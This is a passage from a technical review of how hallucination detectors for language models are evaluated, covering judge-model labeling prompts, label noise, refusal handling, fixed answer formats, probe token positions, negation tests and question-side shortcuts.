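Judge models can label for faithfulness or factual correctness, depending on the prompt. The researchers gave seven judges a short faithfulness prompt that told them not to use outside knowledge, then a factual-correctness prompt with explicit rules to distinguish claims the reference contradicts from claims it omits. The table shows kappa with the main annotator for five of the judges, under the first prompt and then the second.

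| Judge | Llama's answers | Gemma's answers | Mistral's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.306 → 0.779 | 0.240 → 0.766 | 0.021 → 0.619 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.530 → 0.756 | 0.498 → 0.770 | 0.194 → 0.626 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.712 → 0.764 | 0.740 → 0.764 | 0.693 → 0.706 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.313 → 0.483 | 0.376 → 0.607 | 0.213 → 0.428 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.370 → 0.303 | 0.227 → 0.470 | 0.278 → 0.218 |

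With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 called 297 of Mistral's 300 answers hallucinated, so a detector's AUROC on those labels would depend on how it scored the other three. The 0.021 doesn't show that GPT-5.4 is a bad judge, because the model may have followed its instructions literally, while Claude Opus 4.7 interpreted them loosely and gave labels close to those for factual correctness. Valjakka and colleagues didn't establish why the two judges differ. That two strong judges can interpret the same prompt so differently is a problem for anyone building a benchmark.

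The second prompt was also much longer, so the improvement might have come from its detail. To test this, the researchers also ran GPT-5-mini with a long faithfulness prompt and a short factual one. Over all 900 answers, the faithfulness prompts gave kappas of 0.409 (short) and 0.305 (long), while the factual ones gave 0.714 (short) and 0.739 (long), so the improvement came from the criterion. The short factual prompt contained only a sentence or two of definition, including "Information absent from the reference is not a hallucination if it is true."

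Another experiment tested whether true additions cause the false alarms. It used answers that both annotators had marked as free of hallucinations. GPT-5.6 Sol shortened each answer to its core by only deleting words, and people checked that the core remained. That left 138 pairs, with a mean length of 48.4 words before the cuts and 15.6 after. GPT-5-mini with the faithfulness prompt wrongly flagged 52.9% of the full answers but only 23.2% of the shortened ones. The labels of 45 answers changed from wrong to right, and four changed the other way. Additions therefore explain more than half of these false alarms, but many remain unexplained.

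The experiment also shows that faithfulness labels can reintroduce the length problem. Longer answers tend to contain more additions, so a detector that only measures length would do well on these labels too.

A factual prompt doesn't fully remove the link between answer length and labeling errors. With that prompt, the three best judges disagreed with the main annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, and on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. Overall, GPT-5-mini made 58 false alarms and missed 66 hallucinations, so unlike word overlap, it doesn't put all long answers in one class.

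Llama-3-8B, a small judge, passed a check with six simple made-up cases, including a correct answer with a true addition, as did all the other judges. But when given the factual prompt and Mistral's real answers, it missed 117 of 153 hallucinations, so a few toy examples are not enough to validate a judge.

The researchers' conclusion that automated labels agree with people much less than people agree with each other is too strong for the best judges. Claude Opus 4.7's agreement with people averaged 0.745 with the factual prompt, which is within the 95% confidence interval for agreement between the two people (0.729 to 0.879).

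The study has other limits. The labels come from one main annotator, and a second annotator disagreed on 14 of 99 TruthfulQA answers. The three answering models are all small, and the questions are all in English with short references. A length limit cut off more than a quarter of the answers (258). Most importantly for hallucination detection, the researchers didn't re-score any detectors, so their results show how labels change but not how much published AUROCs would change.

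### Different labels, different winners

In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared 14 methods for scoring a model's uncertainty. They labeled the same answers with several word-overlap measures and several judges. On two of the datasets, CoQA and SQuAD, the methods ranked differently under the judges' labels than under most word-overlap measures.

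They then asked how much a researcher could gain by picking a convenient label source. For each method, they counted how often it finished in the top three using labels averaged over judges, and how often it did so using the label source that suited it best.

| Method | Top three, average over judges | Top three, most favorable labels |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability in the answer | 12.5% | 50.0% |
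| Perplexity | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Probability of the model's top answer | 37.5% | 68.8% |
| Answer length | 31.2% | 56.2% |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalized | 56.2% | 66.7% |
| EigenScore | 12.5% | 25.0% |

Perplexity can look like a weak or strong method on the same answers, depending on the labels. Even with the judges' labels, answer length reached the top three more often than EigenScore. But EigenScore is the only method in the comparison that uses hidden states, so the table provides no direct evidence about trained probes.

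The label a judge model gives an answer may change if a researcher reruns the judge, rewords the prompt or switches to another model. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that with a single judge, the standard deviation of a method's AUROC could reach 0.04. Two standard deviations would then be a margin of about 0.08 either way, which is larger than the improvements many papers claim.

Their remedy is to use $K$ combinations of judge and prompt, compute the AUROC separately with each set of labels $y_k$, and average the results:

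$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{AUROC}(s,\, y_k),$$

where $s$ stands for the detector's scores. This isn't the same as taking a majority vote on each answer and computing one AUROC. Four judges roughly halve the standard deviation, and the benefit tails off after about ten. Questions on which the judges split are also worth inspecting, because the reference answer itself may be at fault.

Averaging removes errors that vary from judge to judge, but not errors that the judges share. Ten judges with a faithfulness prompt would all wrongly penalize the claim about the capital of Victoria. Even with good prompts, judges tend to make the same errors. In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, the commercial judges with factual-correctness prompts agreed more with one another (average kappa of 0.78) than with the main annotator (kappa between 0.65 and 0.75).

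For this reason, the other remedy that Ielanskyi and colleagues propose is more convincing where it applies. They use tasks that a program can mark exactly, such as code that must pass unit tests or text that must obey stated constraints. On the constrained-text task, most judges' labels produced quite different rankings of the uncertainty methods than the exact marks did. Only the largest judges did reasonably well, and only with a prompt written for the task. Unit tests can't check factual answers, such as who wrote *Emma*, so factual benchmarks still need judges or people. To combine results across tasks, Ielanskyi and colleagues use the Elo rating from chess, treating each pairing of a model and a dataset as a game between two methods, which the method with the better score wins.

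### A probe that learns its judge

Unlike the methods in that comparison, a trained probe learns from correctness labels. If the same judge labels both the training and test answers, the probe can score higher by learning the judge's mistakes.

Suppose a set of 100 answers contains 40 false ones, 30 correct ones with a true addition, and 30 plain correct ones. A judge model that labels by faithfulness marks the first two groups, 70 answers in all, as hallucinated. One probe learns to reproduce the judge's labels exactly, and another detects falsehood perfectly.

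| Probe | AUROC on the judge's labels | AUROC on the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates the judge | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Detects falsehood | 0.79 | 1.00 |

On a test that uses only the judge's labels, the wrong probe would score higher by a wide margin. Learning to imitate the judge may not be hard, since it is presumably easy to tell from a hidden state whether an answer continues after its core.

Researchers commonly train and test a detector on labels from the same judge. In *DRIFT* (unrelated to the detector of that name in *PARALLAX*), Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to label answers for a probe on middle-layer hidden states. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.940 on TriviaQA with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.785 for semantic entropy. The probe was trained on thousands of GPT-4o's labels and semantic entropy on none, so any quirks in those labels would favor the probe. The probe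 also did well when trained on one dataset and tested on another, with AUROCs of roughly 0.75 to 0.93. This is good evidence that it did not just learn the quirks of a single dataset, but it may still have learned those of GPT-4o, which labeled all the datasets.

The risk grows when the judge has no reference. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, Fujikawa and Sato (2026) trained detectors on labels from GPT-5 mini. For LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long factual answers, the judge had to rely on its own knowledge. If the judge shares a misconception with the model under test, it will label the misconception correct, and the detector will learn to do the same.

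Judge models' judgments contain patterns that a classifier can learn. *Who's Your Judge?* (2025) trained a classifier to distinguish models' judgments from human ones, and found that the models' judgments depended on the length and style of the text. Those judgments were about quality rather than truth, so the finding shows only that the problem is plausible.

Testing whether a probe has learned to reproduce the judge's labels, errors included, requires a second label source and a human-labeled sample. Another judge with the same prompt will share too many of the first judge's errors. A judge from a different model family with a different prompt gives a better contrast, as does exact matching on questions with one-word answers. The most useful test items are those the training judge labeled incorrectly. If the probe's predictions match the judge's labels on these items, it has learned to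 reproduce them; if they match the human labels, it has learned something closer to the truth despite the bad training labels.

Such a test needs more human labels than papers usually collect. In *HALP* (2026), a study of probes on models that process images and text, a GPT-4 judge matched the consensus of three experts on 97% of 200 examples. Errors that rare can't inflate a score by much, but they leave only about six answers for testing whether a probe reproduces the judge's errors. At the 14% error rate of GPT-5-mini in the study by Valjakka and colleagues, 200 answers would include about 28 errors.

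How people mark the sample also matters. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports kappas of 0.799 and 0.860 between its judge and two people who worked independently, and 0.792 between the two people. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a benchmark of hallucinations in code, reports a higher figure, 0.91 on 138 responses, but its researchers first re-examined every answer on which they disagreed with the judge. This can only raise agreement, because they did not re-examine the answers on which they agreed with the judge, where both might have been wrong. People must also apply the criterion that the benchmark claims to measure. If it claims to measure truth but they mark faithfulness, they will confirm the judge's mistakes about truth.

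### Refusals and partly correct answers

"I don't know" is neither correct nor false, and researchers disagree about how to count it. Janiak and colleagues count refusals as hallucinations in their study of ROUGE-L. Valjakka and colleagues count them as free of hallucination because they contain no false claim. *CHORD* has its judge label abstentions separately, then merges them with the correct answers. *Refusing the Impossible* keeps them as a separate outcome.

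The choice of how to label refusals can decide whether a detector appears to work. Suppose a model gives 50 correct answers, 30 false ones and 20 refusals, and a detector gives every refusal the same high score and every other response the same low score. Its AUROC is 0.70 if refusals count as hallucinations, 0.36 if they count as correct, and 0.50 if the researcher drops them. Refusals are easy to recognize from their wording, so a trained probe can learn whichever convention its labels follow and get a higher AUROC as a result. Sampling methods can't adapt like this. Ten refusals to one question all mean the same thing, so their semantic entropy is low. Counting refusals as hallucinations therefore puts these methods at a disadvantage. The cleanest solution is to label refusals separately, as the *CHORD* judge does, and report the AUROC without them.

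Partly correct answers raise a similar problem. Valjakka and colleagues label the whole answer, so "Melbourne, the capital of Queensland" is a hallucination even though it answers the question. A judge that only compares the final answer with the reference could reasonably mark it correct. The two criteria in the formal definitions agree on this case, but a third criterion, whether the core answer is correct, gives a different label. In *Refusing the Impossible*, most disagreements between judges and people also involved partly correct output, in this case code that used a real software package but called a function the package doesn't have.

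A single label for a whole answer also doesn't show where the mistake is or how much it matters. One wrong date in a long biography gets the same label as a biography of the wrong person. Splitting an answer into claims and labeling each one suits long answers better and gives a probe a more precise target. But the labeler still has to decide whether a true claim missing from the reference counts as a hallucination.

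## Fixed answer formats

Many labeling problems disappear if the model has to answer with a letter, "yes" or "no", or a short phrase. A program can mark such answers almost without error, and they are too short to contain an additional true statement or a partly correct sentence. But the format also changes what a detector has to detect, because it determines where the probe reads, which answers are possible and how often a guess succeeds.

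| Format | Token the probe usually reads | Chance of a lucky guess | Marking | Possible shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, four options | option letter | 25% | exact | some letters are wrong more often |
| Yes/no question | "yes" or "no" | 50% | exact | one of the two words is wrong more often |
| Supplied true/false statement | last word of the statement | none, since the model doesn't answer | comes with the dataset | sentence template, negation |
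| Short phrase | last token of the phrase | near zero | easy, apart from synonyms | some answers are usually right |

Lucky guesses put a ceiling on the AUROC. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses at random among $m$ options on the rest. The share of its correct answers that are lucky guesses is

$$g = \frac{1-k}{1-k+mk}.$$

A model's activations don't distinguish lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so a detector can at best rank every guess as more likely to be a hallucination than every known answer. This limits its expected AUROC to at most $1 - g/2$, where $g$ is the fraction of correct answers that are lucky guesses. For a model that knows half the answers, the limit is 0.83 on yes/no questions, 0.90 on questions with four options, and nearly 1.0 on open-ended questions. A detector can therefore score lower on yes/no questions than on open-ended ones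 even if it recognizes guesses perfectly in both.

### Letters, polarity and templates

A fixed format can also raise the score. Take a model that picks "A" whenever it doesn't know, and give it 100 multiple-choice questions on which each of the four letters is right 25 times. If it knows 60 answers, 15 for each letter, it answers "A" to the other 40 and gets 10 of them right. All 30 of its errors are then "A", but only 25 of its 70 correct answers are. A detector that looks only at the letter gets

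$$\frac{45 + \tfrac12 \cdot 25}{70} \approx 0.82 .$$

Shuffling the options doesn't help, because the imbalance comes from the model's guesses, not the answer key. A control given only the letter would reveal the imbalance, and comparing only answers with the same letter would remove it.

On yes/no questions, a detector can beat chance by using only whether the model answered "yes" or "no". If a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 balanced questions and says "yes" to the other 40, all 20 of its errors are "yes" answers, and a detector that flags every "yes" gets an AUROC of 0.69.

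True/false statements usually come from a template with one slot for the subject and one for the property. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis et al., 2025) criticizes the use of templates in Azaria and Mitchell's SAPLMA data because random substitution produces absurd falsehoods, such as a zebra that flies, and because some slots have very few possible values. An element's standard state, for example, can only be solid, liquid or gas.

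When statements can end in only a few values, a detector can easily learn a shortcut. Suppose 90 elements are solids and 10 are gases, and a researcher makes each false statement by swapping the two words. "Solid" then ends 90 true statements and 10 false ones, so labeling every "solid" statement true and every "gas" statement false is right 90% of the time without using the element's name. Azaria and Mitchell blocked this particular rule by testing on a topic absent from the training data, which a random split over all topics doesn't do.

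Short phrases avoid most of these problems. Researchers usually get them by putting a few example answers in the prompt, which also narrows the gap between ROUGE-L and judge labels. But the hidden state at the end of the phrase still encodes which phrase it is, and a probe can learn that some answers are usually right. The format also changes the errors, because a model that would have hedged or declined in conversation now has to guess, and the test counts a wrong guess as a hallucination.

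### Reading at the exact answer

In free text, the last token can be far from the answer. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that names Hartford as the capital of Connecticut and then describes the city. They trained probes at the "exact answer tokens", the tokens that, if changed, would alter whether the answer is correct. In this example, those are the tokens of "Hartford".

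They let four models answer freely on most of ten datasets, and excluded refusals. For each model and dataset, they trained logistic regressions at several token positions and used validation data to choose the layer. The last token of the exact answer and the token right after it generally worked best. The table compares the exact answer's last token with the last token of the whole text, and with the best score from token probabilities, logits (the raw numbers behind those probabilities) or asking the model whether its answer is true.

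| Model and dataset | Probe, last token of text | Probe, exact answer | Best output-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b-instruct, TriviaQA | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct, TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Mistral-7b, TriviaQA | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Llama3-8b, TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct, math | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct, math | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
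| Mistral-7b-instruct, Winobias | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct, Winobias | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.65 |

The gain ranges from 0.01 to 0.18, so the token position can matter more than the choice of detector. It also affects the baselines. With Mistral-7b-instruct on TriviaQA, the lowest token probability scored 0.59 over the whole text and 0.74 over the exact answer. A paper that moved only its own probe to the better position would overstate the probe's advantage. Orgad and colleagues moved both the probe and the baselines, but their statement that the probe beats every baseline is too strong. On TriviaQA, the lowest probability within the exact answer matches or beats the probe for the two base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions.

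The high scores on Winobias could also come from detecting stereotypes rather than truth. Each item has two professions and a gendered pronoun, and the model has to decide which profession the pronoun refers to. Models tend to choose the stereotyped one, so a probe could predict many errors by recognizing a stereotyped pairing.

Small answer sets can also distort the output-based methods. When the answer is a single token, as it mostly is in the sentiment task, the mean, minimum and maximum probability are the same, so three baselines become one. On a task with three permitted labels, the mean probability over the exact answer scored 0.02 for the base Mistral model, which is almost perfect separation in the wrong direction. The paper doesn't discuss this figure. It may be an error, or the label words may split into different numbers of tokens, which would change the mean for reasons unrelated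 to confidence.

The method's biggest weakness is that it needs the reference answer in advance. For factual questions, Orgad and colleagues first searched the model's text for the reference answer. If they didn't find it, they asked Mistral-7b-instruct to extract the answer, with up to five attempts, and dropped the item if that failed. The program therefore found most correct answers by string matching and most wrong ones by extraction. If the two procedures stop at slightly different places, such as before and after a surname, the hidden state reveals which procedure found the token, and therefore the likely label, even after failed extractions are dropped.

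A user also has no reference answer to search for. In a trial on 1,000 TriviaQA items, the four models extracted answers from their own output in 95% to 99% of cases, so the method could work without a reference answer. But the trial measured only whether extraction succeeded. A fair test would use extraction for both right and wrong answers and report the AUROC.

The models in that study are now old, and later work avoids searching for a single answer. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that scores every token as the model writes, without needing to identify beforehand which one matters.

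### What happens after "not"

A probe that detects truth should still work when "not" is added to a statement. A probe can fail this test by tracking how strongly words are associated, since "Paris" and "France" go together as much in the false statement "Paris is not in France" as in the true statement "Paris is in France". If a probe that tracks only association has an AUROC of $A$ on plain statements, it has an AUROC of $1-A$ on their negations.

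Levinstein and Herrmann ran this kind of test on SAPLMA. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports their finding that the classifiers failed to generalize even to negated versions of their own training data.

Haller and colleagues argue that the fault lies in the trained probe, not in the model's representations. When they trained new probes on negated statements and tested them on other negated statements, the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B didn't fall. But this experiment can't show whether the probes detect truth or association. If every training statement contains "not", a probe can learn to label a statement false when the things it mentions go together. It can get the same AUROC as before just by reversing the sign of its weights.

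An even mixture of plain and negated statements would be a better test. Association alone scores 0.5 on it, and so does any weighted sum of association and the presence of "not", because whether association indicates truth depends on whether the statement is negated. A linear probe can do well on the mixture only if the hidden state has a direction that represents this interaction, which is much closer to what people mean by a truth direction.

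### Falsehoods the model might have written

Servedio and colleagues tested whether SAPLMA depends on absurd falsehoods. They first reproduced the original results closely, then built a harder dataset from the same tables:

1. For each true statement, they filled the property slot with every other value in the table.
2. The model under test computed the perplexity of each version.
3. They kept a fact only if its true version was among the 10% with the lowest perplexity, as a sign that the model knew it.
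4. They drew the false statement at random from versions whose perplexity was less than 1.1 times that of the true one, favoring the more plausible ones.

This left 1,570 statements for Llama-2-7b, half of them true. The table gives accuracy at layer 16 on held-out topics.

| Topic | Original data | New test, original training | New test, new training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
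| Inventions | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Elements | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Animals | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Companies | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Average | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Implausible falsehoods made the original test easier, especially for animals, although the margin of error there is about nine points because there were only 116 animal statements. Most of the signal remains, however, and the classifier can't have relied only on how likely the text was, because the false statements were often more probable than the true ones.

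The results were much worse when the model wrote the text. Servedio and colleagues had each model answer TriviaQA questions ten times, used GPT-4o mini to mark the answers, and kept the questions that the model got right about half the time. They trained new classifiers on these answers, holding out one quiz website at a time. For Llama, the classifiers' average accuracy was between 0.56 and 0.59 across the five layers, and tuning the threshold didn't help.

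This large drop was measured on an unusually hard test. Each question supplies about as many right answers as wrong ones, so a detector can't use the question's difficulty to predict whether an answer is right. The test also includes only questions that the model answers inconsistently. In ordinary use, the model gives many of its correct answers every time, and those should be easier to separate from errors. The data also differ from the template statements in subject, wording and label source, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of format alone.

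Orgad and colleagues got more encouraging results when comparing answers to the same question. They sampled 30 answers per TriviaQA question and used the exact-answer probe to pick one. For Mistral-7b-instruct, the probe's choices were right 71% of the time, compared with 67% for a majority vote and 63% for the model's default answer. For the base version of Mistral, they were right 62% of the time, slightly less often than the default answer. The hidden states seem to contain some information about which of several answers is right, but how much depends on the model and perhaps on which token is probed.

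### Typos, word order and translation

Haller and colleagues also altered statements by adding up to five typos or scattered punctuation marks, putting the words in the order Yoda uses in *Star Wars*, or translating the text into French or Spanish. They tested ten models on altered versions of SAPLMA's statements and of question-answer pairs from three benchmarks, including TruthfulQA. As with negation, they trained and tested each probe on the same kind of altered text, so a low score can't just mean that the probe had never seen typos.

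On SAPLMA's original statements, Llama-3.1-8B's probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.96, though the folds mixed all six topics, so the probes could still use the "solid" shortcut. The AUROC fell as the alterations made the text less probable to the model. Haller and colleagues summarize this fall as the slope of AUROC against perplexity. For their small neural-network probe on Llama-3.1-8B, the slope was about −0.4 on SAPLMA's statements, −0.8 on OpenBookQA (science questions) and −1.8 on MMLU (a broad set of exam questions). Translation lowered the AUROC without raising perplexity. The AUROC was no more robust on questions that the model answered correctly in the standard test than on the rest.

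The slopes support the direction of the effect but not its size. The paper calls them standardized, but a fully standardized slope in a regression with one predictor is a correlation, which can't go below −1, and the reported values go down to −5.3. The slopes are also a poor basis for comparing models. Llama-3.1-70B has the steepest slopes, but if the same typos raise a large model's perplexity less, the same loss of AUROC produces a steeper slope. The linear probe's slope for Gemma-3-4B was 0.00 on all four datasets, which could mean that the probe was perfectly robust or that it never learned anything.

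Some of the changes may also affect more than surface form. A typo in "atomic number 34" can change the claim, which makes the label wrong. Yoda's word order moves the property away from the end of the sentence, so the probe no longer reads at the word that decides the truth. Orgad and colleagues found that token position mattered a great deal, so some of the representation's apparent brittleness might come from probing at the wrong token.

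Most tests also fix the persona, with the model answering as an ordinary assistant. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) had three models answer in the role of people with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 human-reviewed responses. Many of the eight existing lie-detection probes it tested on these responses failed, particularly when the right and wrong answers came from the same persona prompt, so that a probe could not score well by recognizing the persona.

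### Long answers

A biography with forty names and dates has no single exact answer, and one label for the whole text is nearly useless. Obeso and colleagues therefore label each entity, such as a name, date or citation. They had models write long factual answers, then used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to find and check the entities. An entity counts as hallucinated if Claude labeled it unsupported or lacked the information to decide.

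A linear probe near the end of the network scores each token, and an entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. Taking the maximum is useful because often only part of an entity is wrong, such as the last digits of a year. However, it could also favor long entities, because they have more tokens that might score high. If models invent full citations more often than years, the detector could look accurate partly because citations are longer, so a length-only control would be worth running here too.

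A second detector, the LoRA probe, also trains small additions to the model's weights, so it changes the hidden states it reads. The table gives AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B and then Llama-3.3-70B. The baseline is the best of perplexity, entropy (the spread of the next-token probabilities) and semantic entropy.

| Test | Best baseline | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.760, 0.714 | 0.854, 0.867 | 0.894, 0.905 |
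| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.665, 0.647 | 0.856, 0.873 | 0.896, 0.906 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.938, 0.842 | 0.918, 0.948 | 0.965, 0.983 |
| MATH (worked solutions) | 0.852, 0.793 | 0.845, 0.864 | 0.885, 0.875 |

With the 8B model, the linear probe does worse than simple entropy on TriviaQA but beats every baseline by at least nine points on long answers. Someone who tested only on TriviaQA would conclude that the probe wasn't worth training.

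Linear probes transferred better from long answers to short ones than the reverse. Probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 of probes trained on TriviaQA when both were tested on TriviaQA. On long answers, probes trained only on TriviaQA scored about 0.10 below those trained on long answers, whatever the size of the training set. Obeso and colleagues conclude that a good long-form detector needs long-form training data. That is probably right, but part of the gap may come from the number of labels, because they counted training examples, and a long answer contains many labeled entities while a trivia answer contains one.

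The labels are also noisy. On Wikipedia passages with planted errors, the Claude pipeline caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. If mistakes at those rates were unrelated to the detector's outputs, even a perfect detector would score at most about 0.82, by the formula for how wrong labels shrink scores. The linear probes scored 0.854 and 0.867. Either Claude is more accurate on real answers than on planted errors, or the probes have learned some of its mistakes. The human check covered only 50 entities (with 84% agreement), too few to determine which. The MATH scores are some evidence that the probes learned more than Claude's labeling patterns, since the labels there mark whether a solution is correct and there are no entities to check.

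Entity labels can also miss errors in how real things relate. "Jane Austen wrote *Middlemarch*" is false, but Jane Austen and *Middlemarch* are both real. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that such errors are hard to capture, though their pipeline sometimes labels a whole phrase when no single entity is at fault. They also don't consider the detector ready for use. On long answers, even the LoRA probe catches only about 70% of hallucinated entities at a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of supported ones.

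### When a fixed format is the right test

This kind of noise is the best reason to keep fixed formats. When the answer is a letter, a difference between two layers, two token positions or two kinds of probe can't come from Claude's search results. Unlike with free text, researchers can also give every letter equal numbers of right and wrong answers, or ask each question with and without "not". With those controls, a good score is evidence that the hidden state at a particular token separates right from wrong answers to that kind of question better than the letter or the polarity could.

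A probe's success on fixed-format answers doesn't support a claim about chatbots, whose wording isn't fixed and whose errors can appear in the middle of a paragraph. The most direct way to test whether the result extends to them is to ask the same questions in open form and apply the probe without retraining it. If the probe still works, answer letters and templates can't explain its success.

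## Cues in the question, and tests on other datasets

When a model writes its own answers to open questions, each question usually has one answer and one label, so the question alone may predict the label quite well. A probe can then score well by recognizing hard questions, even if it detects nothing about the answer. Datasets that supply both a correct and an incorrect answer to each question avoid this problem, because every question appears with both labels.

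### A rule that only names the topic

Suppose a model answers 100 history questions and 100 science questions, and gets 80 of the history questions wrong but only 20 of the science questions. A detector gives every history answer a score of 1 and every science answer a score of 0. With 100 hallucinations and 100 correct answers, there are 10,000 pairs to compare. In 80 × 80 = 6,400 of them, the hallucination is about history and the correct answer is about science, so the detector ranks them correctly. In 20 × 20 = 400 pairs it ranks them the wrong way round, and the other 3,200 are ties. The AUROC is

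$$\frac{6400 + \tfrac12 \cdot 3200}{10000} = 0.80 .$$

The same detector scores 0.5 on history alone and 0.5 on science alone. The combined score doesn't show this because only the 3,200 tied pairs compare two answers on the same topic.

For any detector that gives only two different scores, there is a quicker formula. If it flags a share $h$ of the hallucinations and leaves a share $c$ of the correct answers unflagged, then

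$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{h + c}{2}.$$

In the example, $h$ and $c$ are both 0.8.

In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) found several cues of this kind in datasets that researchers use to test hallucination detectors. Topic was a strong cue in ParaRel, a set of short factual prompts, where Llama-3-8B's accuracy was skewed toward 0 or 1 depending on the topic. The type of question matters too, because a model can guess the answer to a yes/no question. On Mintaka, a set of 20,000 trivia questions, Llama got 73% of the yes/no questions right but 40% of those with numeric answers.

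Incomplete answer lists also create a cue unrelated to what the model knows. In ParaRel, the only accepted answer for Daniel Bernoulli's field of work is "physics", although he was also a mathematician. Many people have worked in more than one field, so the dataset marks many correct answers to this type of question as wrong. A probe can match those labels by flagging every "field of work" question.

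### Measuring what the question gives away

Seo and colleagues divide the information in a hidden state into two parts. Question-side information, such as the topic and type of question, is the same for every model. Model-side information, such as whether the model has learned the relevant fact, is specific to one model. They count only the use of model-side information as self-awareness.

To estimate the question's part, they use sBERT, a text-encoding model with only 22.7 million parameters, which they assume can recognize a topic but is too small to store many facts. They train a small neural network to predict from sBERT's encoding of the question whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct will answer correctly. This network is a question-only control, because it gets no information from Llama except the training labels. Its score is called the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE). The researchers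 then train a network of the same design on Llama's hidden state just before the answer begins, and treat its advantage over the control as the model-side part.

The control reached an AUROC of 0.68 on both HaluEval's questions and SimpleQuestions. The table gives the results for the other four datasets, including versions from which the researchers removed a cue. "New topics" means that the training and test questions cover different topics. The Explain dataset consists of requests such as "Please give me an explanation about Simone Biles". The last column, which is not from the paper, divides the probe's gain over the control by the difference between 1.0 and the control's AUROC.

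| Dataset | Question-only control | Probe | Gain | Gain as share of room left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 | 35% |
| ParaRel, new topics | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 | 30% |
| Mintaka | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.104 | 31% |
| Mintaka, no yes/no or number questions | 0.641 | 0.757 | 0.116 | 32% |
| Mintaka, the same with new topics | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.112 | 29% |
| HotpotQA | 0.701 | 0.806 | 0.104 | 35% |
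| HotpotQA, no comparison questions | 0.554 | 0.732 | 0.178 | 40% |
| Explain | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.153 | 50% |
| Explain, new topics | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.067 | 17% |

(For the unmodified Mintaka and HotpotQA, the paper prints gains of 0.085 and 0.122. It seems to have subtracted HaluEval's figures by mistake.)

The probe scores 0.888 on ParaRel, but a control classifier with no access to Llama scores 0.826. A paper that reports only the probe's score on such a dataset therefore shows very little about hidden states. Still, the probe beats the control in every row, so the question's topic and type, at least as sBERT encodes them, don't fully explain the probe's performance.

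Methods that use Llama's confidence in its first word depend less on the cues. Seo and colleagues told the model to answer in one word, then averaged the probabilities of its most likely first tokens. This method scored 0.692 on the original ParaRel, far below the probe, but on new topics it scored 0.731 to the probe's 0.703. On Explain, the probe stayed ahead even on new topics. Seo and colleagues don't compute a model-side part for confidence because, they argue, a single number can't encode a topic. But confidence can be lower on hard topics or higher on easy types of question. With the ordinary prompt, the AUROC of confidence on HotpotQA fell from 0.749 to 0.688 when the comparison questions were removed.

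### Whether the two parts add up

Subtracting the control's score from the probe's relies on an assumption that Seo and colleagues state openly. Writing $Q$ for question-side and $M$ for model-side information, they assume

$$\text{AUROC}(Q, M) \approx \text{AUROC}(Q) + \text{AUROC}(M).$$

The equation can't be literally true. Useless information has an AUROC of 0.5, so two useless sources would add up to a perfect score of 1. The equation makes more sense if each AUROC stands for its distance from 0.5, but even then it fails in simple cases.

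On the combined history and science questions, a perfect probe that uses only model-side information has an AUROC of 1.0 and the control has 0.80, so subtraction leaves 0.20 for model-side information. On the history questions alone, the control has 0.5, so subtraction leaves 0.50, although the probe and the history answers are the same. The estimate is smaller on the combined set because an AUROC can't exceed 1.0, and because a perfect model-side signal also predicts that history answers are more often wrong. Anything that both the question and the model-side information predict is counted as the question's contribution.

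The paper describes AQE as a Shapley analysis, a game-theory method for dividing a result among contributors. A full Shapley value would average over both orders of adding the question and the model-side information. In the example, model-side information adds 0.20 when it comes second and 0.50 when it comes first, so its value would be 0.35 and the question's would be 0.15. Seo and colleagues use only the order that starts with the question. They had little choice, since nobody knows how to extract the model-side part of a hidden state by itself.

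This matters for one of their conclusions. They find that the gain is larger once they remove cues, and infer that the probe then makes more use of model-side information. But on ParaRel, Mintaka and HotpotQA, the gain is a fairly constant 29% to 40% of the available room (last column of the table), so it may be larger only because the control leaves more room. On Explain, the gain shrinks by more than half once cues are removed.

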